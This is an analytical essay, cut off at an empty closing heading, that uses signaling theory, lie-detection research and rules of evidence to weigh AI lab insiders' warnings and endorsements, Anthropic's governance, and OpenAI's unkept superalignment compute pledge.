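Michael Spence, in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), imagined employers who cannot tell able workers from less able ones. An able worker is worth 2 units of pay to an employer and a less able worker is worth 1. Either can study before applying. Studying teaches them nothing useful in this model, but each year of it costs an able worker half a unit and a less able worker, who finds it harder, a whole unit. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone who has studied for a year and a half and 1 to everyone else. An able worker studies because she spends 0.75 to gain 1, but a less able worker doesn't, because he would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain. Employers can then trust the diploma as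 a sign of ability.

Employers can use the diploma to tell the two kinds of worker apart because it costs one kind more than the other. If employers required less than one year of study, both kinds would do it, and if they required more than two, neither would, so a high cost alone does not make a signal informative.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) studies cheap talk, in which a speaker faces no penalty for anything he says and the listener cannot check it. Its main example can be applied to an insider who knows how dangerous AI is on a scale from 0 to 100, while the public thinks every level equally likely. The insider wants people to react as if the danger were 10 points higher than it is, perhaps because he thinks they are complacent. If they believed his exact figure, he would add 10 to it. Knowing this, they would subtract 10, so he would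 add more, and soon the figures would mean nothing.

He can still tell them whether the danger is above or below 30. They will then react as if it were 65 or 15, the middle of the range he names. When the true level is exactly 30, he wants a reaction of 40, halfway between the two, so he has no reason to prefer either message. At any other level, he prefers the true message. With a bias of 10 points, this is as much detail as he can credibly give. If he wanted people to react as if the danger were 25 or more points higher than it is, nothing he said would be informative.

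Real insiders face some penalty for false statements, because colleagues can contradict them. But nobody could easily penalise Coxon for misreporting a private conversation or for making a forecast that fails years from now, so most of his thread is close to cheap talk. That is why his departure attracted so much interest as evidence.

### What leaving early shows

The shares would have been worth the same to Coxon whether or not he believed his own warnings, but he would have had to work two more months to get them. He told the Wall Street Journal that even working on safety at Anthropic "felt like being complicit in the race". Those months would have been unpleasant for someone who believed that, so giving up the shares would have been a smaller sacrifice than for someone who saw the months as ordinary work before a large payment.

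Suppose that, among researchers who quit with a public warning, 20% of the sincere ones and 2% of the insincere ones leave shortly before their shares vest. The likelihood ratio is 10, which takes a reader from even odds to 91% on Coxon's sincerity. Waiting would have been very little evidence against him, because on these figures 80% of sincere people wait too, some perhaps to give the money to charity.

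Sincerity supports some of his statements far more than others. If he is honest, he almost certainly heard senior colleagues say they were afraid, because he could hardly be mistaken about that. His honesty is weaker evidence for his forecast, because he and many of his colleagues were already worried when they arrived at the labs. He had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger of AI escaping human control, while still at school. Suppose that half of researchers like him would come to expect a catastrophe if one were really likely, and 40% would expect one even if it were not. Then even if a reader is certain that he means what he says, the likelihood ratio is only 1.25. A reader who thought there was a 10% chance that his forecast was right should move to about 12%.

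In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport reaches a similar position more angrily. He assumes that Anthropic's staff believe what they say, but blames their belief on an almost religious ideology. He doubts that today's kind of AI system can become superintelligent by itself.

The 10 to 1 figure may also be too generous. Forlini wrote that Coxon gave up his shares, but Coxon had not earned them yet, and anyone who leaves a company loses the shares they would have earned by staying. Coxon was unusual in leaving so close to the date when he would have earned them. A former OpenAI employee who refused to sign the exit papers before May 2024 risked units he had already earned, which is harder to do. The size of Coxon's loss is not public, but it could have been large. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns,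 warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion.

Coxon's OpenAI equity may have made him rich enough that losing his Anthropic shares made little difference to him. He had spent about three years at OpenAI, which hoped to list at over $1 trillion. Giving up his OpenAI equity as well would have been a stronger signal.

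### Whether warnings of doom are marketing

Many critics think talk of extinction helps sell AI. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of it are really saying their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) calls such warnings "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that advertises the power of a technology. He points out that technology leaders have a poor record as forecasters, citing Bill Gates's 2004 promise that spam would disappear within two years.

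Outsiders have good reason to discount warnings from executives who are about to sell shares. A chief executive who believed in the danger would mention it, but one who only wanted investors to think his product was powerful might do the same, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The objection that warnings about AI are meant to raise a company's valuation is weaker against Coxon. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. That is true of Anthropic, but if frightening talk raises the value of AI companies in general, his OpenAI equity would benefit. But he also wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models, and he urged lab researchers to consider whether they should carry on as they were. Someone trying to promote a share sale would be unlikely to say either.

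Coxon gave a better answer in the thread. He said that executives and senior researchers, if anything, tone down their public statements to sound sensible, and express fear in private. If the warnings were marketing, one would expect these people to sound alarmed in public and relaxed among themselves. Outsiders have only his word for what he heard, but they can test the claim whenever a lawsuit or a leak makes private messages public.

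Researchers outside the labs have also expressed these fears. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Many machine-learning researchers had no lab shares to promote.

Seymour's argument does not depend on anyone lying, though. People like to think their work matters, and a researcher who has spent three years building AI may find it easier to believe that it is terrible than that it is overrated. Giving up shares does nothing to rule out that kind of error.

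### Colleagues who agreed in public

Two current Anthropic employees soon backed parts of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was right about what staff believe, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on overseeing AI systems, said he was posting in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

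Under US federal rules, a court can admit hearsay from someone who is unavailable to testify if it is a statement against interest. Such a statement is so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court limited the rule. Police had found cocaine in Reginald Harris's rental car, and Harris told an investigator he was carrying it for a man called Williamson. Harris incriminated himself by admitting he knew about the cocaine, but naming someone more important may have helped him. The court held that the rule covers only the remarks that incriminate the speaker, not the rest of the same confession.

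Outsiders can divide up Hubinger's post in the same way. He wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", which means making AI far more capable than people do what they intend, and that the company was not clearly on track to have one. That looks like a statement against interest, because he presumably owned shares in Anthropic and was admitting that his own field's work was unfinished weeks before the company hoped to sell shares. He also wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". Any loyal employee might say that, so the admission next to it doesn't make it more credible. The admission doesn't support his later reassurance that the risk from present models is low either, though Coxon agrees that today's AI is not yet a threat to civilisation.

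Giving an estimate of more than 10% was less risky for Hubinger than it sounds. Anthropic's founders have warned about AI for years, and five days after the resignation Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." An oil company employee who said there was a 10% chance that the company's product would kill everyone would soon lose their job, but at Anthropic this is close to a conventional opinion. Public worry about alignment may even bring more money and staff to the people who work on it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that the figure is a personal estimate and that many serious researchers give much lower ones.

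Marks went further against his employer's interest when he gave commercial pressure as one reason companies keep building, along with the reason Anthropic prefers to talk about, fear of less responsible competitors. He also wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align AI, only methods that "nudge" it towards better behaviour. Both remarks deserve more weight than his claim about senior staff. He risked little by making that claim, and it depends on whom he talks to.

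Lichtenberg reported that a third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Benton is a poor independent witness because he and Coxon had been teammates at the International Mathematical Olympiad. ChinaTechNews adds that Benton had already left Anthropic in August, which would mean he had less to lose by agreeing.

Hubinger and Marks are excellent witnesses to their own beliefs, and their statements make it very likely that Coxon described his colleagues' fears accurately. But neither endorsed the charge in his thread that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, and Hubinger came close to denying it.

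### Rewards other than money

People give up money for many reasons besides telling the truth. Coxon became famous overnight, and he seems to have planned for at least some publicity. paddo reported that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and that three accounts focused on AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. The timing shows that he expected an audience, but that isn't sinister, since anybody who wants people to hear a warning will talk to a newspaper first.

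The attention Coxon expected when he resigned matters for judging his sincerity, not the attention he got. His X account had fewer than a hundred followers. The last well-known resignation from Anthropic, by Mrinank Sharma in February, had reached about a million views, so Coxon could reasonably have hoped for a similar number and a few days of interviews. It is hard to believe he foresaw the 169 million views he got.

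Coxon could have resigned in November with his first shares and still drawn attention by posting the same thread. An insincere person would leave early only if giving up the equity, or speaking before Anthropic's share sale, brought enough extra admiration to make up for the lost money. It might have, because Axios made the lost equity the subject of its story. If this possibility raises the share of insincere people who leave early from 2% to 10%, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 2, and a reader who starts at even odds ends up 67% confident that he was sincere, instead of 91%.

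The respect of friends can matter more to a person than public fame. Coxon had moved in rationalist circles in London, where many people worry about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had helped organise the 2024 "right to warn" letter, encouraged him to resign while they walked through the Berkeley campus. People in that community see a researcher who quits a lab on principle as a hero, and may expect one who stays to justify it. Kokotajlo now leads a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, so Coxon could see that leaving a lab need not end a career. A person can want this kind of approval and still be sincere, but it makes leaving a smaller sacrifice than it would seem from the lost shares alone.

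Coxon said he was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web. Outsiders will be able to check whether he does. If he takes a highly paid job at another lab within a year or two, they should reconsider how sincere he was in September 2026. A modest job at a campaign group would be harder to interpret, since both a sincere person and someone who had enjoyed the attention would want one.

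## Anthropic staff who vouch for their leaders

When Hubinger said Anthropic was "trying its best", he was vouching for its character, and many of his colleagues would probably do the same. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. The founders were therefore betting that Anthropic's leaders would be more trustworthy, and its staff are the main witnesses on whether they were right.

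### Why the staff might be right

Seven people founded Anthropic in 2021 after working together at OpenAI, and all seven still shared a controlling vote when the company filed to sell shares in October 2026. They have presumably seen one another lose arguments, change plans and talk about competitors in private. If one of them had been faking concern about safety all that time, some of the other six would probably have noticed and left.

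Ordinary employees see less than the founders but much more than outsiders. Several told a visitor that staff asked Dario Amodei probing questions at company meetings and in internal chat channels, and that he gave real answers. An insincere leader would have to keep his story consistent for years in front of people who had joined because they were worried about AI.

Anthropic staff who vouch for their leaders risk their own reputations. Nolan reports that most of the early employees came from the AI safety community, where their friends would remember if they had defended a fraud. Some had already resigned from OpenAI in protest, so they were evidently willing to leave a lab whose leaders they distrusted.

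A deliberate deception would also be hard to keep secret. Suppose fifty people had to know about it, and each had a 5% chance per year of telling somebody. The secret would have about an 8% chance of lasting one year and less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of lasting three.

### A critic's case and the replies

In November 2025 a critic argued in a LessWrong post that Anthropic would remain untrustworthy unless its governance changed. He gathered public statements and reports from unnamed insiders on matters including revisions to the company's scaling policy and its non-disparagement terms. He concluded that the leaders told different people different things and kept changing their minds in whatever direction suited the company.

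In support of the second charge, the critic argued that if the leaders were honestly learning, some of their changes of mind should have made them more cautious and others less, but nearly all made them less cautious. Suppose there were six changes, all towards less caution. An honest leader who was equally likely to move in either direction would have a 1 in 64 chance of producing that pattern, while a leader who always followed commercial advantage would be certain to produce it, which gives a likelihood ratio of 64 in favour of the critic's view.

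But the six changes may have had a single cause. A leader who became convinced that competitors would never slow down might honestly revise all six positions. If there is a 25% chance that an honest leader would change their mind in this way, the ratio falls from 64 to just under 4.

One commenter complained that the critic was trying to lower trust in Anthropic rather than find out what was going on there. He wanted to know whether "untrustworthy" meant worse than other labs, companies in general or most people. He also said readers couldn't tell which statements the critic had evidence for and which he had inferred, citing the claim that an executive "would have known" that something he said was false. The objection is fair because a false statement isn't necessarily a lie, a distinction that also came up in the cases of Altman and McCandlish. The commenter held about two-thirds of his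 wealth in OpenAI shares, so he had no obvious financial reason to defend its main competitor.

The critic replied that a system with many parts can still be untrustworthy as a whole, and asked people to point out factual errors. When a reader showed that a quotation from an Anthropic employee was really someone's recollection of a conversation, the critic removed it and apologised. This correction makes the rest of his evidence somewhat more credible, but not his inferences about motives.

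The most useful exchange was about what dishonesty would look like. One reader suggested that either the leaders were still pursuing Anthropic's mission and their private explanations to staff were true, or they were using their persuasiveness, and information the staff lacked, to make self-serving decisions look like part of the mission. Another commenter thought a coordinated deception of staff was extremely implausible, because the company was full of the kind of people who had quit OpenAI in protest. He thought outsiders should worry about well-meaning leaders who have biased beliefs, report events selectively without feeling that they are deceiving anyone, or lose track of things in a busy company.

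The critic said this was closer to his own view. He and the company's defenders could therefore agree on much of what staff say about their leaders' sincerity. Fifty people would struggle to keep a secret, which is a good argument against a conspiracy, but a leader can fool himself without accomplices, so there would be no secret to leak.

A member of Anthropic's alignment team also replied. He said he had a lot of non-public information that pointed to very different conclusions, and that he knew some of the critic's sources had lied about Anthropic before. Another reader answered that this amounted to asking everyone to defer to his judgment. That seems right, though confidentiality may have left him no alternative. The team member also said he kept a written list of "redlines" that would make him quit in protest. Because the list is private, outsiders learn only that he has limits. If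 he published it, they could infer from his staying that, as far as he knew, the leaders had not crossed any of those lines.

Knowing that a lab's leaders are honest would not settle every question about their intentions. One participant, who thought it was probably good that Anthropic had built such advanced models, said its leaders were much less worried than he was about AI turning against people. He expected them to keep building more powerful models when the evidence of danger was ambiguous, and pointed out that this had nothing to do with whether they were honest.

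### What an endorsement is worth

Suppose an Anthropic employee has a 90% chance of calling the leaders honest if they are honest, and a 70% chance if they are not. Her endorsement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, which would raise a reader's estimate that the leaders are honest from 50% to 56%. Ten such endorsements would have a combined ratio of about 12 if the employees had formed their opinions independently. But if they formed them at the same company meetings, the ten endorsements may be little more evidence than one.

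An employee who declines to vouch for the leaders when asked gives stronger evidence than one who agrees. On the same figures, an employee declines 10% of the time if the leaders are honest and 30% of the time if they are not, so a refusal favours dishonesty by 3 to 1. It would take five independent endorsements to outweigh one refusal.

There are several reasons to expect a figure as high as 70% even for dishonest leaders. One is that people choose where to work. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the charitable funder Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help Anthropic decide what character its AI models should have. He said publicly that he felt more comfortable going there than to some competitors because he thought better of its attitude to safety. He held this opinion before he started, so if he still holds it in 2027, outsiders shouldn't treat it as something he learned on the inside.

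Carlsmith wrote that the technology had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He was wary of relying on the company to do the right thing when this would badly damage its business, and wished he were more confident that it would drop out of the race if that became the right choice. Outsiders should give these doubts more weight than his general approval, because they concern the situation where a leader's sincerity would matter most, and because he expressed them just before joining the company.

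Employees also see only the parts of the company their jobs involve. Nolan puts Anthropic's staff at more than 5,000. If Amodei talked privately with a different employee every working day, he would need about 20 years to meet them all. A safety researcher who does meet him will mostly hear him talk about safety, and is much less likely to see him negotiate with an investor.

Employees' public statements are more favourable than their private views, at least on average. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind has advised listeners to assume that anyone representing a large company is not fully speaking their mind, and said that companies' press departments often require the right to edit podcasts. Carlsmith negotiated more freedom and needs Anthropic's approval only for writing about his work there, though he recognised that informal pressure could still affect what he wrote.

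### Shares and unnoticed bias

Carlsmith also decided to accept shares in Anthropic, at least for now. A reader asked why he was comfortable with this, since he might one day have to report that a model was unsafe and would lose a lot of money if the company listened. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He said he was weighing it against the good he could do by donating the money and ordinary benefits such as security and helping his family.

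Another Anthropic employee said the shares made little difference. This employee had often argued internally for things that would cost the company money, and did not notice the shares affecting these decisions "basically at all". A reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. This is correct, and it makes the employee's report almost worthless as evidence on this point, because the employee would notice nothing whether the shares had no effect or an unconscious one.

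The employee readily admitted to other sources of bias, including a social circle of colleagues, a stable and prestigious job, and the pleasure of having inside knowledge. Another commenter recalled an argument that having all one's friends believe something distorts judgment more than owning shares does. If so, outsiders who look only at shareholdings will miss the larger source of bias.

According to one employee, Anthropic adds three shares for every one that its earlier staff donate to charity, on up to half of their holdings. Promising shares to charity removes only part of the conflict of interest, because an employee who hopes to pay for malaria nets or safety research still wants the share price to rise. She may find this bias harder to notice than greed, because she associates it with doing good.

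### A former employee who still admires them

An endorsement is more convincing when it comes from someone who has left the company and is criticising it. Zarkesh (2026), who had led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, resigned after almost two years there, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. About three months later, in November 2026, he wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that Amodei was "driven by an immense care for the world" and that the company selected altruistic people as employees and leaders.

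A critic like Zarkesh has less reason than a loyal employee to praise Amodei, and leaving the praise out would have made his letter more damaging. If such a critic would praise a sincere leader 50% of the time and an insincere one 20% of the time, his praise has a likelihood ratio of 2.5, about twice that of an ordinary endorsement. But even 2.5 may be too high, because Zarkesh had joined Anthropic believing in its leaders' good intentions, and he addressed the letter to former colleagues he hoped to persuade.

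Zarkesh's explanation of how good intentions went wrong is more useful than his verdict on Amodei. If employees believe their company is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromising on safety easier to justify. He was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind. He also thought the company had an incentive to think badly of its competitors, because thinking well of them would make its own speed harder to justify.

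He had begun to doubt the company while he was there, but says he "didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left". He wrote that people who see themselves as altruists find it extraordinarily uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. He had once likened the company's culture to a hive mind, according to 凤凰网, but had not realised that its distrust of other labs might be turning potential partners into enemies.

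His letter is also a reason for caution about what Anthropic staff say about other labs' leaders. Zarkesh came to think his attitude to Sam Altman had been "far too cynical", according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026). This suggests that some of the low opinion of Altman at Anthropic comes from the environment there rather than from independent observation. It doesn't show that Altman is honest, since Zarkesh never worked for him.

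Leaving may have replaced one set of biases with another. In the three months after he resigned, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, AI safety researchers and journalists, which strengthened the doubts that had made him leave. Someone who has given up a good job wants to believe the decision was right, as does someone who stays. Still, unlike most people who talk about the company's leaders, he has seen it from inside and outside.

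Zarkesh says that few people leave Anthropic. Resignations make endorsements from the remaining staff less informative, but a low rate of resignation is itself evidence in the leaders' favour. Suppose again that 10 in 100 employees would doubt honest leaders and 30 in 100 would doubt dishonest ones, and that half of the doubters resign. Then 95% of the remaining staff would endorse honest leaders and 82% would endorse dishonest ones, so an endorsement would raise the odds that the leaders are honest by a factor of only 1.15. But dishonest leaders would lose 15 in every 100 employees, while honest ones would lose only 5. The low rate of resignation is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be because the company was about to list its shares, which gave even unhappy employees a reason to wait.

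### How well people detect lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged whether a speaker was lying. These people were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They accepted 61% of the true statements but recognised only 47% of the lies.

These people believed 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies. When one of them judged a speaker truthful, the likelihood ratio was therefore 61 to 53, or about 1.15, which would move a reader from even odds to 54%. An employee who says she looked Amodei in the eye and believed him may be adding about that much evidence.

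In *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), Bond and DePaulo found that people differ little in their ability to spot lies but a lot in how honest they seem, whether or not they are telling the truth. An employee who considers herself a good judge of people is therefore probably no better at spotting lies than anyone else. Leaders who persuade investors to hand over billions of dollars may also be unusually good at seeming sincere, which would make an employee's impression of them even less informative.

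Most of these experiments used strangers, short statements and low stakes, so they leave out insiders' main advantage. Hee Sun Park, Timothy Levine and colleagues asked about 200 students to recall a lie they had uncovered and how they had done it (*How People Really Detect Lies*, 2002). Most had heard the truth from someone else, found physical evidence or received a confession, often days or months later. Hardly any had relied only on how the liar behaved at the time.

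Insiders are well placed to catch lies this way because they can read documents and ask colleagues what they know. Murati says she did this at OpenAI when she checked Altman's account with Kwon. An outsider should ask an employee who vouches for a leader whether she ever had the chance to check something he told her against another source. If she did so a dozen times and he was always right, her testimony is worth far more than 1.3 to 1.

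Knowing someone for a long time can make people better able to check what that person says, but less inclined to do it. In a 1986 study of dating couples, Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks found that the more confident people were that they could read their partner, the more readily they assumed the partner was telling the truth, and the worse they became at spotting lies. The study didn't cover colleagues, but staff who have trusted a leader for five years may also have stopped checking what the leader tells them.

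### How far character predicts conduct

Even if the staff are right that Amodei is honest and cares about safety, an outsider still wants to know what he will do in a particular situation, such as when a competitor is about to release a stronger model and his safety team asks for three more months.

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested how well honesty in one situation predicts honesty in another. For *Studies in Deceit* (1928), they gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat in tests and games, steal small sums and lie about their behaviour. The average correlation between honesty in one kind of test and honesty in another was about 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If the scores followed a bell curve, a child who was more honest than average in one test had about a 57% chance of being more honest than average in the next.

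Some psychologists took results like this to mean that character hardly exists. Seymour Epstein objected in 1979 that one act measures a person poorly, and showed that averages of behavior over many occasions are much more stable. Given Hartshorne and May's figure, a child's average over nine tests would correlate at about 0.73 with his average over nine others. A colleague who has watched someone for years can therefore know a lot about how he usually behaves.

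But the decision about the competitor's model is a single act. Even a perfect measure of a child's average honesty would raise the 57% only to about 66% for one new test. An adult who runs a company may well be more consistent than a schoolchild, though he also faces stronger temptations.

Hartshorne and May found that children were much more consistent when the situation stayed the same. A child who copied from an answer key once was likely to do it again. 凤凰网 reports that Zarkesh praised Amodei for his kindness to employees, but this is therefore weak evidence that he is candid with regulators. What he did the last time safety required a sacrifice is a better guide to how he will handle the next such choice.

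### Why courts restrict character evidence

Under Rule 404 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, lawyers generally can't use evidence of someone's character to prove that he acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. For example, a prosecutor can't argue that a man probably committed a theft because he is dishonest. One exception lets a criminal defendant call witnesses to his good character, but the prosecution may then respond with evidence of its own.

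In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court explained that judges exclude character evidence because it may weigh "too much with the jury", not because it is irrelevant. Jurors may convict a man for his past rather than for the act he is charged with. People judging an AI lab face a similar danger. Once they decide that its chief executive is a liar or a saint, they may stop looking at what he did in the case at hand.

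The court also approved a way of testing character witnesses. Solomon Michelson, accused of bribing a tax official, had called several people to say he had a good reputation. The prosecutor asked them whether they had heard of his arrest for receiving stolen goods many years before. A witness who hadn't heard of it might not know his reputation well, and one who had might have low standards.

A journalist could similarly ask Anthropic employees who vouch for their leaders whether they knew about the company's secret non-disparagement agreements before Habryka wrote about them. Any who didn't know had less access than they thought. The others could explain why knowing hadn't changed their minds, and their reasons might be good.

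Under Rule 404, lawyers may use some evidence of a person's other acts to show that he intended something, knew about it or did not do it by mistake. An outsider who wants to know whether a misleading statement was deliberate can likewise look for similar statements in similar circumstances.

Outsiders shouldn't copy the courts completely. A jury decides what someone did in the past and can usually hear from witnesses to the act. Someone deciding whether to work for a lab or give it a government contract has to predict acts that haven't happened yet, so even a little evidence about character is better than none.

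### Rules that bind whoever leads

Hume wanted people to judge witnesses by their record, but he gave different advice about people in power. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), he wrote that when designing a government, "every man must be supposed a knave". He found it odd that a maxim could be true in politics and false in fact. He explained this by saying that people are generally more honest in private life than in public, and will go further for their party than for themselves. Zarkesh describes a similar pattern in employees who would not cheat for their own benefit but could justify a great deal to keep Anthropic ahead.

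On this view, outsiders should want rules that would restrain an insincere leader. They don't have to decide whether Amodei is sincere, because even if he is, he might change or one day hand the company over to someone who isn't. The LessWrong critic said he hoped his post would encourage governance that did not depend on trustworthy leaders.

Anthropic's founders have set up something like this, although it also gives them a great deal of power. The terms are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the main classes of voting shares.

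| Shares | Who holds them | What they control | When the power ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class T, a single share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election of a majority of the board | No end date |
| Class F, a single share | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the remaining directors | When fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days |
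| Class A | The public and the founders, among others | The other 49.9% | No end date |

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust hold a share that gives them no claim on the company's profits. The trust had four trustees and one empty seat in October. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were Ben Bernanke, who once led the Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

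The best argument for this arrangement is that it lets the leaders keep expensive promises. At most public companies, shareholders can replace directors who give up too much profit. Anthropic has insulated itself from that pressure, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so an investor who objected to a delay could sell his shares but not vote the leaders out. The Trust also gives people outside the company's management a formal way to restrain the leaders, and it will remain after the founders have gone.

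The founders can't use their share of the votes entirely as they like, either. If most of them don't agree on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, are only two of the seven founders, so they would need support from others. But all seven have similar backgrounds and have worked together for years, and Zarkesh's letter is a warning about how easily such people come to share the same mistakes.

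Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million, which is roughly 1.4% of the company. With Anthropic worth about $1 trillion, a founder who kept the pledge would still have nearly $3 billion. The pledge is decent evidence that they aren't mainly after personal wealth, and will be much better evidence once they carry it out. It doesn't reduce their control, because the founders' share keeps its 50.1% however many ordinary shares they give away.

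The arrangement protects the founders from everyone else as well as from greedy investors. A shareholder who thought the company was taking reckless risks would be as powerless as one who wanted a bigger dividend. In the filing, the company justifies the founders' vote by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", another favourable character report that they had an interest in making. KSL adds that Anthropic is using an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee for board nominations and governance. Companies normally reserve those places for independent directors.

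The Trust also has weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, and concludes from the filing that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. He thinks the trustees look like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Someone who has run a central bank may be excellent at standing up to a chief executive, but would have to rely on others, mostly Anthropic's own staff, to judge whether a model was dangerous.

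The Trust had not fully used its power to appoint directors when the company filed. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists seven board seats in early October, four of which the Trust could fill. The Trust had left one of its four empty, so its three directors sat with three others, including both Amodeis, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trustees could have appointed a fourth director at any time, so the vacancy may only show that they saw no urgent need for a majority.

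Altman returned to OpenAI after his staff threatened to leave, which is a reason to doubt that a board majority would be enough for the Trust. If the Trust's directors ever dismissed Amodei, the employees who now vouch for him would have a large say in whether he stayed dismissed, and they would own shares whose price might depend on the outcome. The Trust would be in a stronger position if some of these employees had promised in advance to respect its decisions.

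Outsiders can't yet judge how secure the Trust is, because the agreement that governs it is not public. loops found nothing in the company's charter from before the share sale that let other shareholders override the Trust, and inferred that any way of dissolving it must be in that agreement. If Anthropic published the agreement, outsiders could at least see who can dissolve the Trust and how many of them would have to agree.

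## Safety promises checked against what the labs did

OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised in writing to give something up for safety. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged computing power to research on controlling very powerful AI. Two months later Anthropic published a policy that required it to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. Outsiders can compare these promises with what each lab later did, even if they can't tell whether its leaders are sincere.

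### Twenty percent of what?

When OpenAI set up the Superalignment team under Sutskever and Leike, it pledged in *Introducing Superalignment* to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to ensuring that AI much smarter than people follows human intentions. Compute is the processing power of specialised chips, and AI companies are short of it, so the pledge sounded like a large commitment.

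In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured "to date" to alignment research over four years. The words "to date" made the pledge smaller than it sounded, because the amount would not grow as OpenAI acquired more chips. If OpenAI had 100 chips that month and its total tripled every year, the 20 pledged chips would be 20% of the total in the first year, 7% in the second, 2% in the third and less than 1% in the fourth.

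The phrase "over the next four years" was also vague. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team, who said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the amount. It might have meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. If the team received 2% in its first year, OpenAI broke its promise under the first reading, fell behind under the second and kept to its schedule under the third. Under the third reading, nobody could prove a breach before July 2027.

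### Leike's complaint about compute

A few days after resigning in May 2024, Leike explained why in a thread on X. CNN (2024) reported that he disagreed with the leadership's "core priorities" and had "reached a breaking point". He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

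Leike's remark about shiny products would be hard to weigh by itself, because he ran a team that wanted more resources, and managers in that position often feel neglected. His remark about compute is easier to check because chip allocations leave records, and OpenAI had named a figure to compare them with.

Half a dozen anonymous sources told Kahn that the team never got close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. The two publications may have talked to some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

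Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but another said the team had struggled from the start. If the five are right, the promise may have been sincere but gone unkept because Sutskever, the only person on the team with enough influence to get chips for it, never came back to work. If the sixth is right, OpenAI made little effort to keep its promise even while Sutskever still had that influence.

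Checking Leike's claim about compute should also change how much weight outsiders give his claim about culture. Suppose there is a 70% chance that he is a careful witness, who would complain about the culture 80% of the time if the complaint were true and 10% of the time if it were false. There is a 30% chance that he is too aggrieved to be a useful guide and would complain 60% of the time either way. He is then about three times as likely to make the complaint if it is true as if it is false.

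Suppose also that reporters checking a claim about compute would support it 95% of the time if it came from a careful witness, and 40% of the time if it came from an aggrieved one. Once they support Leike's claim, the chance that he is careful rises from 70% to 85%, and the ratio for his complaint about culture rises to 4.4. If they had found that his team had plenty of chips, the ratio would have fallen to 1.2, and that complaint would be very weak evidence.

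The shortage itself is also evidence about the culture. Every team at OpenAI probably wanted more chips than it got, so there might be a 20% chance that even leaders who put safety first would have repeatedly refused this team. If the chance was 60% for leaders who cared more about products, the shortage raises the odds that safety had lost priority by another factor of 3. A reader who started at even odds would then be 93% confident that it had.

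### OpenAI's answer

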